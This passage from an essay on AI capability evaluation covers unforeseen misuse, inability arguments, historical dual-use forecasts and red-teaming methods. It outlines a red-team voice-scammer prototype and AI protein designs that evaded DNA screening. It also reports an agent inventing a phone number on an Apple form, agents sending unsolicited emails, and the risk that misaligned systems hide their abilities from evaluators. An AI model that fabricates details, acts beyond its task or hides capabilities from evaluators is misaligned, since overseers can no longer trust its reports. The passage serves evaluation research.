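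General ability also predicts average performance better than exceptions. Zhu's average of the other benchmarks predicted the missing scores with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If such errors follow a bell curve, about one prediction in 40 would be too low by at least 0.93 standard deviations. In those cases, a model predicted to be average would beat at least about 82% of the others. That is a small risk for someone choosing a model for office work, but an attacker can try many tasks and needs only one where the model does much better than predicted.

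The strong correlations partly reflect progress over time. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks agree more than they would if the models compared were the same age. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the size of this drop is very uncertain. The choice of benchmarks also matters because, according to the neuropsychological study, many popular ones may measure the same thing. If so, their agreement reveals little about other kinds of tasks.

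There are also signs that models' abilities are becoming less even across tasks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later group had just four models, so this is weak evidence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller component, of borderline significance, that distinguishes models that are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. An evaluator who tested such a model mainly on images could underestimate its ability as an agent.

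A correlation shows how models rank against each other. If every current model could do some harmful thing equally well, their scores on it would not vary and no factor would reflect it.

### The missing skill

A second defence doesn't depend on abilities being correlated. If every pathway to a harm requires a certain skill and the model lacks it, the model fails on every pathway, including those nobody has imagined. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It is the most attractive of the three defences because one well-chosen test could cover any number of unlisted uses.

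The logic is sound as far as it goes. A chain of necessary steps can't succeed more often than its weakest step. If a model completes one step 2% of the time, it completes the whole chain at most 2% of the time, however good it is at the rest. (This applies to a single attempt. Someone who can try the difficult step 100 times, and can tell when it has worked, has an 87% chance of getting through it if the attempts are independent.)

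The argument assumes that every pathway requires the skill. Evaluators usually identify bottlenecks by studying the pathways they know, so the claim that unknown pathways share the same bottleneck is a guess unless something like a law of nature supports it. The argument also assumes that the model itself must supply the skill. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, the model failed because the question's demand on the second scale was 4. If a user does that part by hand, the demands left for the model are (0, 0, 1, 0), and the prediction changes from failure to success.

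Even very basic skills can be unnecessary. A model that can't process images might still name the town where a photograph was taken, if it has enough knowledge and a user types out the shop signs and describes the style of the road markings and the shape of the hills. In biology, someone who lacks the skill to do an experiment could send the work to trained staff or an automated laboratory.

The inability argument is therefore strongest when the pathway clearly requires the missing skill and the skill is hard to obtain elsewhere. Judgement about which of several new ideas is worth pursuing might qualify, because in Kettle's experiment it came from a person with years of experience. But a skilled attacker would already have that judgement, so the model's lack of it helps only against people who lack it too.

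An AI system acting alone has no human user to fill the gaps in its abilities, but it could still fill them by using tools, hiring people or calling on other models. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with its developers', might use abilities that evaluators failed to draw out. With human misuse, evaluators need to worry only about the abilities that people can get the model to use.

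### When models pass the hardest tests

An inability argument depends on the model failing at something. As models improve, they pass more of the tests they used to fail, so evaluators have to find a harder step or give up the argument. For example, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for helping to develop new kinds of weapon largely because experts found its original ideas and strategic judgement weak. The model may really lack these skills, but the finding rests on people's impressions, which could differ with another group of experts or a better way of working with the model.

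Krakauer calls a benchmark saturated when leading models approach its ceiling, roughly above 90%, and their scores no longer differ enough to be informative. A saturated test still sets a lower bound on capability but no longer provides evidence of an upper bound, because a model that can barely pass gets about the same score as one that could do far more. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose higher time-horizon estimates were in a range where the test had almost no tasks.

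Saturation also weakens predictions based on general ability. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to have no upper limit, but their collection contains few questions at the highest levels, and the best models answered a good share of those correctly. Without harder questions, any estimate of where such a model's abilities end is a guess.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but doing so becomes slow and expensive. Suppose a new test has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 40 hours, and two specialists must attempt each task to provide a human baseline. That is 4,000 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one full-time person, before anyone has tested a model. By the time the test is ready, a new model may be able to pass it. A harder version of a known task also restores an upper bound only on the known threat, and provides little evidence about other threats.

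### Leaving room for surprises

A developer that accepts all this can still build in a safety margin, *M*. If a model becomes dangerous at some level *D*, the developer acts at the lower level *D* − *M*. A model that tests below that line is safe as long as testers have underestimated it by less than *M*. Engineers similarly don't know every load a bridge will carry, so they make it several times stronger than the expected loads require.

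A safety margin works only if the developer knows roughly how much a model's score could rise unexpectedly. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can exploit 60% of the flaws in some test, and the developer promises to act at 30%. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold, which would have carried it past both levels at once.

Developers also try to leave a margin of time by looking for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They hope the gap will be long enough to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart found this idea stated openly in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks and implied in OpenAI's. They describe two ways it can fail. The gap may be shorter than the time between evaluations, so that the dangerous ability arrives before the next test. Or both abilities may appear together, perhaps because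 a single improvement produced them.

More fundamentally, a margin helps only if the surprise affects what the developer is measuring. It can allow for a better scaffold for a known kind of attack. OpenAI could have demanded a much higher refusal rate for identifying faces, but no result on that test would have shown whether the model could locate streets. The equivalent in bridge design is a danger unrelated to load, such as corrosion.

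Margins are still worth having. Developers could estimate how wide to make them by checking how much new scaffolds and prompts have improved older models since release. Barnett and Thiergart recommend red lines much more conservative than reliable tests would require. But a wide margin will stop or delay many harmless models. Barnett and Thiergart warn that when a model crosses a line, the developer will have strong commercial reasons to look for a quick fix or to argue that the test was too immature to count.

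### From capability to harm

Premise 3 seems right about capable models, although their general ability makes some surprises unlikely and the lack of a necessary skill can rule others out. But the conclusion concerns what a model can be used for, and a harmful capability doesn't always lead to harm. A person who discovers a dangerous use may still need materials, money, helpers and time, and may get caught. In the Active Site trial, novices had access to models that outscored most virologists on written tests, but almost none of the novices completed the core laboratory sequence.

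According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho similarly argue that forecasts of AI rapidly bringing about nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft often rest only on AI becoming more capable, without serious analysis of how hard such things are to build. Any newly discovered misuse deserves the same analysis. If the hardest part of a plan is obtaining a controlled material, a model that improves all the other parts may change very little.

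New uses also tend to spread slowly. Hobbyists reportedly got GPT-3 to reason step by step more than a year before the best-known academic paper on the method appeared. Such a delay can give defenders time to notice a new danger.

Neither real-world obstacles nor slow adoption makes a low score evidence of safety, because both would apply whatever the model had scored. A developer who relies on obstacles has to examine them directly and ask whether a model could help someone get around them. Slow adoption is less reassuring when a single attacker could do great damage, and it can delay defenders as much as attackers. The obstacles also vary greatly between harms. Making a virus requires a laboratory, while finding a stranger's street may require only a photograph and access to the right model.

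## How past forecasts of dual-use technologies went wrong

A developer who relies on practical obstacles is forecasting that they will continue to work. Experts made similar forecasts about earlier dual-use technologies, and some of their mistakes are well documented. In most of the famous cases, someone had thought of the technology's eventual use before it appeared.

### Atomic power and the laser

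By 1933, physicists could break up atomic nuclei by firing particles at them. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that did this with protons, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the nucleus, reviewed the field at a meeting in Leicester. He called the proton method "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to atoms for power "was talking moonshine", according to the London *Times* report quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a blog post on the history of the talk. The journal *Nature* repeated the warning in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), shortly after predicting that the neutron would be a very powerful research tool.

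Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. Europhysics News (2011) points out that his remark holds for a single reaction but not for a chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction that autumn while walking through London and thinking about the remark. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. In *England 1933*, a transcript of his recollections, Szilard says he had already read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic bombs, without thinking that it might come true.

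Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and had it kept secret, but he couldn't name an element that behaved as he needed, and the reactions he described would not have worked. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in 1938. The first working chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942, just over nine years after Rutherford's talk. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* says that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. That is generous, because the reactor ran on fission, which he had not foreseen.

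To foresee the use, forecasters needed to ask whether any reaction could release more of the particles that trigger it than it uses up. Szilard asked this within weeks, but nobody could answer it for another five years. Asking still helped, because he had already worked out much of what fission would mean by the time news of it came.

Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, one of the most famous bad forecasts in science, may also have been insincere. *Advent calendar #23* cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford privately foresaw a terrible weapon and played down atomic energy to delay it.

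In the late 1950s, physicists were working out how to build a laser. *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, describes how patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, at first refused to apply for a patent on it. They thought the laser had little to do with the company's business because light had never been important in communications. Bell did eventually apply, and the patent it received in 1960 had "communications system" in its title, so someone there had evidently seen that use for the laser.

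Lasers were not useful for telephone calls until engineers could send light a long way through glass fibres, and only primitive fibres existed in the early 1960s. In 1966, the best transatlantic telephone cable carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, about 30 years after the lawyers' refusal, could carry 40,000. Even in 1981, a book on the telecommunications industry that Rosenberg calls excellent did not discuss fibre optics. The lawyers would have needed to ask what the laser could do if another invention complemented it.

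Besides carrying telephone calls, the laser came to have uses that nobody at Bell had any reason to list. Surgeons now repair detached retinas with it, textile firms cut cloth with it, and Rosenberg quotes a newspaper report of lasers powerful enough to shoot down missiles.

### Insecticides and mousepox

Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was looking for new insecticides in the 1930s. Nobody seems to have forecast that his compounds would become weapons. According to the medical review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, he was accidentally exposed to a drop of a new compound on 23 December 1936. His pupils shrank and he had trouble breathing.

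The military use became obvious almost at once. A 1935 ordinance required German companies to report inventions with military potential. Jeffrey Lockwood, who has written a history of insects as weapons, says Schrader understood the strategic implications. The army had him demonstrate the compound in Berlin and gave him a new laboratory. Germany was producing it in quantity by 1942 but did not use it in battle. The first country to use it in battle was Iraq, in the 1980s, almost half a century after the discovery.

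Anyone who had asked what an insecticide might do to people could have found the danger earlier by testing it on animals, because human and insect nerves work in similar ways. They could not have worked it out from theory, since the Germans only began to understand how the compounds worked towards the end of the war. The German government wanted the weapon, and the ordinance applied to it even though nobody had foreseen it, because the ordinance contained no list of weapons to look for.

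Around 2000, Australian scientists underestimated a risk they had identified themselves. They were developing a way to control mouse populations and planned to add an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0* records that they told their reviewers beforehand that the modified virus might kill the mice. They thought this unlikely because earlier test mice had been genetically resistant to mousepox. Two review bodies approved the work and raised no concerns beyond routine containment.

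The modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. That alarmed people because mousepox is related to smallpox, and a similar change might help smallpox evade its vaccine. The experiment's unexpected result was immediately apparent, but nobody is known to have made such a smallpox virus since the scientists published their results in 2001.

Experts still disagree about how surprising the result was. Ronald Jackson, one of the scientists, later noted that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in another pox virus. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a second group at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable and the experiment should never have gone ahead. The reviewers knew the outcome was possible, but they needed to ask what it would mean for people if it happened, even though it was unlikely.

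### Airliners and a drug-discovery model

Before September 2001, American officials knew that terrorists hijacked planes and that suicide bombers used trucks and boats. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report on the attacks, lists many people who had considered that terrorists might use a plane in a suicide attack. In 1998, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Planners at NORAD, the military command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, but dropped it partly because they thought it was too unrealistic.

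The 9/11 Commission wrote that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined" before the 2001 attacks. In August 1999, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) named a "suicide hijacking operation" as one of the main ways al-Qaeda might seize a plane, but its analysts judged it unlikely because "it does not offer an opportunity for dialogue" about freeing prisoners.

The FAA's forecast depended on its view that hijackers wanted to negotiate. If its analysts had asked what hijackers with a different goal would need, they would have arrived at a pilot who was willing to die. The Commission thinks such an analysis would soon have identified finding one as the terrorists' main difficulty, since they had never before had someone who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have become a warning sign. In the summer of 2001, the FBI had a report of suspicious flight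 students in Arizona and a suspect under arrest in Minnesota, but no one was looking for a pattern in flight training.

The drug-discovery case is the most recent and the closest to AI evaluation. The American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used software that designed molecules and penalised those likely to be toxic. A Swiss conference on arms control invited the company to talk about how people might misuse such tools. Urbina and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck" them, despite decades of work with computers and AI (quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*).

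An invitation from people who worked on weapons led staff at the company to ask what their software would do for someone who wanted the opposite of what its makers wanted. To prepare, they reversed one function so that the software rewarded toxicity, and within hours it had designed thousands of potentially dangerous molecules, none of which they made. Anyone at the company could have asked the same question years earlier.

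Some risk researchers had already considered that drug-discovery AI could be used to design toxic molecules. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the drug-discovery community's shock surprised him more than the finding did. Fabio Urbina, first author of the paper that reported the finding, said in the same article that he had never seen a machine-learning paper in his field discuss how people could misuse its work, while papers on language models sometimes spent a page and a half on misuse.

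### Four kinds of error

The six forecasts, or failures to forecast, went wrong in different ways.

| Case | Who had already imagined the use | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic power | H. G. Wells, in fiction | Judged infeasible |
| Laser in telephony | People at Bell Labs, but not its patent lawyers | Imagined but ignored |
| Nerve agents | Apparently nobody | Not imagined |
| Mousepox | The scientists who ran the experiment | Imagined but ignored |
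| Airliners as weapons | Clarke, NORAD and the FAA, among others | Imagined but ignored |
| Reversed drug-discovery model | Arms-control specialists, but not the company | Not imagined by its makers |

Strictly, a use is unlisted only if it was not imagined beforehand. In two of the six cases, the technology's makers had not imagined the use. Only in the case of the nerve agents had nobody imagined it, and even there the German government had anticipated that civilian research would produce weapons of some kind.

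A fourth kind of error is to get the timing wrong. None of the six is mainly a timing error, but Terence Tao's guess that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 was. Forecasts that a technology is infeasible often turn out to be timing errors, because they are true only of its present form. In 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while existing engines weighed little more than one. Rosenberg reports that within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. He similarly defends the head of IBM, who saw almost no market for computers in the late 1940s. The first electronic computers filled a large room and had 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes, and the IBM forecast was probably right for machines like that.

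It is easy in hindsight to find someone who had the right idea, so finding one is weak evidence that evaluators mainly need to take existing ideas more seriously. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one among tens or hundreds of thousands. With that many warnings, almost any attack would have matched one. Assessing them all would also have been a lot of work. If there were 50,000 and each took an hour, they would have occupied one analyst for about 28 years, or all 30 to 40 analysts at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center for most of a year.

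AI developers have the same difficulty. The internet probably already contains descriptions of most of the harmful uses people will find for the next model, along with far more uses that will never work. A test can therefore miss a use that was publicly described, because nobody had a good reason to pick it out from the rest.

### Feared uses that did not appear

Forecasters have also been wrong in the other direction. Germany had nerve agents for most of the Second World War, and its enemies had nothing comparable, yet it never used them in battle. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* suggests a practical reason, and finds little evidence for the popular explanation that Hitler had been gassed as a soldier and hated the weapon. German strategy relied on sending troops in quickly behind the bombers, and gas would have contaminated the ground they had to cross. Fear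 of retaliation with other gases probably mattered too. A forecast based only on how deadly the weapon was would have missed both reasons.

Lewis and colleagues describe a false alarm from 2013. Researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and a journal let them withhold its genetic sequence for fear of misuse. When other laboratories received samples, their tests contradicted the earlier findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had limited how many groups could check the claim or work on a treatment.

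Even if the claim had been right, a toxin would have been hard to turn into a weapon of mass killing. State weapons programmes struggled to spread highly lethal toxins over large areas, and a terrorist group would need considerable expertise to get from a sequence to a weapon. Lewis and colleagues list money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge (skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down) among the limits on who can misuse a discovery. Anyone trying to turn the drug company's computer designs into a usable chemical weapon would face similar obstacles. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University, who was not involved in the work, warns in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that generating so many candidates so quickly could speed up the process.

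In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time other researchers had built a copy. OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This forecast was partly wrong about timing, though many people now remember it as a false alarm. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its later, much better models, but that using them did not seem to have gained the operations much of an audience. Besides text, a propagandist needs convincing accounts and people who will read what they post, and human writers were already cheap.

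Forecasts of misuse are hard to score fairly. If a feared use does not appear, the fear may have been exaggerated, the precautions may have worked, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. For GPT-2, all three are possible. OpenAI withheld the full model for most of 2019, and machine-written spam is difficult to recognise.

### How accurate technology forecasts are

Systematic studies check every forecast in an old set, so they do not depend on which mistakes became famous. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) examined a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. For computers and communications, the share was about 80%, which Albright connects with the steady, rapid improvement of computing hardware.

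*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether a development would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect a development too late as too early. Recent forecasts about AI have also erred in both directions. Superforecasters thought another Millennium problem was unlikely to be solved in 2026, but they and other experts overestimated how many novices would finish the Active Site laboratory tasks.

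These figures measure how many of the listed developments happened, but an evaluator needs to know the list's coverage, which is the share of actual developments it included. Suppose a forecaster lists 100 developments and 45 of them occur, an accuracy of 45%. If 90 important developments occurred in that period, the list included half of them. With the same accuracy, it would have included only 5% if 900 had occurred. Calculating coverage would require a complete record of what happened, and deciding what counts as one development is harder than checking a forecast.

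### Why famous surprises give no base rate

The cases above cannot show what share of new technologies turn out to have a serious unforeseen misuse (the base rate), because people remember these cases for their surprises. The rate would be 10% if they came from a group of 60 comparable technologies, but 0.1% if they came from a group of 6,000.

Rosenberg calls his evidence anecdotal and says he deliberately chose cases that include many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. He also notes that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. His choice of cases is reasonable for explaining why people misjudge successful inventions, but it doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong. For every scientist who, like Rutherford, wrongly dismissed a technology, there may be hundreds who correctly dismissed one, and few people write histories of machines that never worked.

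Surprises can also be missing from the public record. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after an alarming result and never published it. Szilard's patent stayed secret until 1949, and military laboratories have presumably found uses that remain classified. The true rate of surprises could therefore be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest, and adding more famous cases would not show which.

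To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could take every proposal that a biosafety committee reviewed in one year, record which misuses the reviewers considered, and check each project 20 years later. But that rate would be for biology projects of that period, and it might not apply to a language model that hundreds of millions of people can try on their own problems.

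### What testers can take from the cases

A single case can show that a type of mistake is possible, and the questions it raises can be asked about other technologies. Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, was to infer that no method would produce power because one method wouldn't. A tester who finds that a model cannot help with an attack can avoid that inference by recording what was missing and repeating the test when it becomes available. In RAND's first trial of cyberattacks, novices had chatbots but no agent that could run commands. With a note about this, readers would have known when the result was likely to become outdated.

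In both the airliner and drug-discovery cases, the danger came from what the user wanted. Product testers usually assume that users share the designer's aims, and threat modelers usually assume that attackers have a familiar motive. Changing the assumed aim takes very little effort. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals needed only a few hours to find out what its software would do once someone had suggested the idea.

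The mousepox experiment suggests that when reviewers think an outcome is unlikely but serious, they should agree beforehand on who will be told and whether the work will pause if it occurs. Agreeing is much harder afterwards, when the scientists have a paper to publish or a company has a model to release.

The 9/11 Commission describes a procedure that intelligence agencies developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how an attack might happen, work out what signs would precede it, collect information on those signs, and build defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The Commission found that, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried" against al-Qaeda. Similarly, AI developers currently examine a few categories of catastrophe in great detail.

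All these questions come from cases where the answer is already known, so they look more effective than they are. Asking "what if someone wanted the opposite?" about a thousand ordinary products would mostly produce dull or impractical answers that someone would have to sort through. The botulinum case shows that acting on a wrong answer has downsides too. A fairer trial would give the questions to people who know a technology only as it stood at some past date, and count both the real uses they find and the false alarms they raise.

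## Red teaming and open-world tests by people

AI developers usually rely on red teams to ask questions such as "what if a user wanted the opposite?" about each new model. But "red teaming" covers two different activities. In one, testers try to make the model produce harms from a known list, for instance by getting it to explain how to build a bomb despite its initial refusal. In the other, they ask what else people could use the model for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes domain-specific red teaming from open-ended red teaming, which explores new risks.

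An open-ended tester with a folder of holiday photographs might have found out in an afternoon how well o3 could locate a street.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 examples of red teaming in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated methods. Some instructions invited testers to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions largely decides which harms an exercise can find, and that the exercise can't show the absence of harms its instructions left out.

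### An open-ended session, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI works with outside testers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template written for an imaginary developer, adds some detail about who should take part and what they need.

Organisers first choose the testers. OpenAI varies their professions, ages, locations and languages, and matches their expertise to the model. For GPT-4, it prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on disinformation and bias. METR's template also calls for lay people, including members of communities that the model might affect.

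Next, the organisers decide which version of the model to provide. A version without safeguards is useful for discovering new risks, but it can be awkward to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. The finished product shows what users will encounter, but if it is already on sale, they may find a dangerous use before the testers do. The interface also affects how people test. A chat window encourages them to explore, a programming interface lets them try thousands of variations, and a data-labelling form steers them towards set tasks. Testers also can't discover uses that depend on tools they don't have. METR's template would give evaluators fine-tuning, a browser and the ability to run scripts as needed.

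For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions. It also suggests starting questions, such as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team starts with a possible harm and works backwards. The team considers what the system can do and where people will use it. It imitates ordinary users as well as attackers, because some harms are unintended.

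In one case, the Microsoft team considered the possibility that new models were more persuasive than older chatbots, and asked how a scammer could use that. The testers got a model to accept the role of scammer and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a working prototype of an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. The speech software was already easy to obtain, so testing only the model's written answers would have missed much of the danger.

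Personas can also prompt ideas. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool in which testers write a short description of a person, and a language model rewrites their test prompts from that person's point of view. Its users became more effective red-teamers overall, but they may not have found more new uses, since a persona can also produce a better way of asking for a familiar harm.

The wording of the instructions makes a difference too. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions to describe a harm broadly, more narrowly or with one specific example. They then had a language model follow each version and attack five models, including itself. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with broad descriptions, 16.1% with narrower ones and 17.3% with specific examples. The gap was much larger for physical harm on the biggest model they attacked, where the broad version succeeded 13.9%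 of the time and the specific one 5.3%, apparently because naming a notorious danger triggered refusals. The experiment is evidence that instructions matter, but it used simulated testers and counted successful attacks rather than different kinds of harm, so it doesn't show which instructions would help people find new uses.

When testers find something, they record the prompt and the model's output, or the whole conversation, along with the type of risk, its severity and their reasons for that rating. If they find a new use, they should also record the tools, documents and knowledge they supplied, since others may be unable to reproduce it without them.

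The last step is to turn what the testers found into a repeatable test. Staff first decide whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and, if not, whether to write one. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the testers' examples, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the prompts that broke the rules. Red-teamers working with GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built an evaluation that detects when the model departs from its preset voices, and the behaviour became one to check for in later models.

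### Protein design and DNA orders

In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. AI tools had become very good at designing proteins, and Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* quotes the question this raised for him, "What about known toxins?"

Companies that make DNA to order screen for toxins and pathogens with software that compares each order with sequences experts already consider dangerous. Horvitz wanted to know whether AI could change a toxin's sequence enough to escape detection while keeping the structure that makes it harmful.

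In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used freely available design software to generate thousands of variants of proteins of concern, then checked whether the screening tools that DNA companies use would flag them. The tools did not flag them reliably. The study was entirely computational, so it shows that the variants could escape detection but not that they would work as toxins.

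The researchers kept the problem confidential while they worked on a fix with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and makers of screening software. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the work took ten months, and the companies had widely adopted the patches before the paper appeared. The review *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the patched software flagged 97% of the AI-generated variants, so about 3% would still get through. Scientists who want the sensitive data must apply to a non-profit, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews their requests.

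This weakness could exist without either technology malfunctioning. The design software produced the kind of protein its user asked for, and the screening software searched for known sequences. The danger came from using the first to get past the second, and a test of either alone could easily have missed it.

The study was only partly open-ended, because Horvitz already knew which harm worried him and which safeguard was meant to prevent it. Only the pathway was new. The Science Media Centre, which gathers expert comments for journalists, published a response that described predicting entirely new proteins of concern as a significant future challenge. The project had advantages that most red teams lack, including a specialist in protein engineering and the cooperation of the companies whose defences it was testing. The study shows that a deliberate search can find a new misuse before anyone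 is known to have tried it, but not how often such searches succeed.

### Long jobs in the real world

Horvitz was checking a specific suspicion, but evaluators can also give an agent a long, realistic job and study whatever it does along the way. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) sets out five dimensions that distinguish such tests from ordinary benchmarks.

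| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A closed test environment | Real users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Also to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
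| Method of evaluation | An average score | Close reading of the agent's logs |

An evaluation doesn't need to meet all five criteria to count as open-world. An Anthropic researcher had Claude agents work in a closed environment to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues still include this evaluation because it was a single long task and people judged the work by examining it in detail.

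A benchmark usually measures average performance, but early warning depends more on the best an agent can do with plenty of money and some help, because something possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common. Suppose an agent plans and carries out a fraud in one attempt out of twenty. That one success shows that the fraud is possible, and a better scaffold could make it routine, even though a score of 5% looks reassuring.

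Human help matters for the same reason. A benchmark records a failure if an agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, but a criminal using the agent would solve the puzzle and let it carry on.

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They already knew that agents could write code, so they wanted to see whether one could also handle the paperwork, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms.

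The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app and submit it, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were unavoidable because they involved Apple's security rules, the researchers' own approval before release or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was avoidable and happened because the agent had forgotten where to find the login details it had been given. When a researcher prompted it to look again, it found another valid key and continued.

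The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on developing and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. Partway through, the agent reorganised this work without prompting and cut its cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number to fill in Apple's form. It had asked for help with the login details but didn't ask about this. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number. A record of only success or failure would have left out both the invented number and the way the agent saved money.

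The result is a warning about spam. At $25 each, 100 apps would cost $2,500 plus monitoring, and most of the initial setup would be needed only once. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their findings four weeks before publishing them. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections to the app, so the experiment didn't show whether the agent could have handled a rejection.

The researchers chose the goal, so the experiment was better suited to revealing unexpected methods than unexpected uses. The AI Village project gives its agents more freedom, with broad goals such as raising money for charity. Its agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, which nobody had assigned as a task.

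Kapoor and colleagues list seven limits of open-world evaluations:

- Other researchers may be unable to repeat a run exactly, and similar tests by different groups may not be comparable.
- A few runs can't rank agents, because luck may make more difference than ability.
- One success under favourable conditions doesn't show how reliable the agent is.
- Judging the work takes experts a lot of time.
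- Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may overlook something important.
- Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved by itself.
- The internet keeps changing, so the same test may be easier a year later, and an agent may simply look up a solution.

The first three problems matter less when the aim is to show that something dangerous is possible, since one genuine success is enough. The problem with logs is more serious when reviewers are looking for unforeseen behaviour, because they don't know in advance what to search for. Kapoor and colleagues released their logs so that others could search them too.

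### What holds human testers back

People tend to test for what they already know. In August 2024, at the hacking conference DEF CON, organisers invited participants to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers gave little direction because they wanted creative and unexpected results. Most participants still tried to get past the model's safeguards, as hackers usually do.

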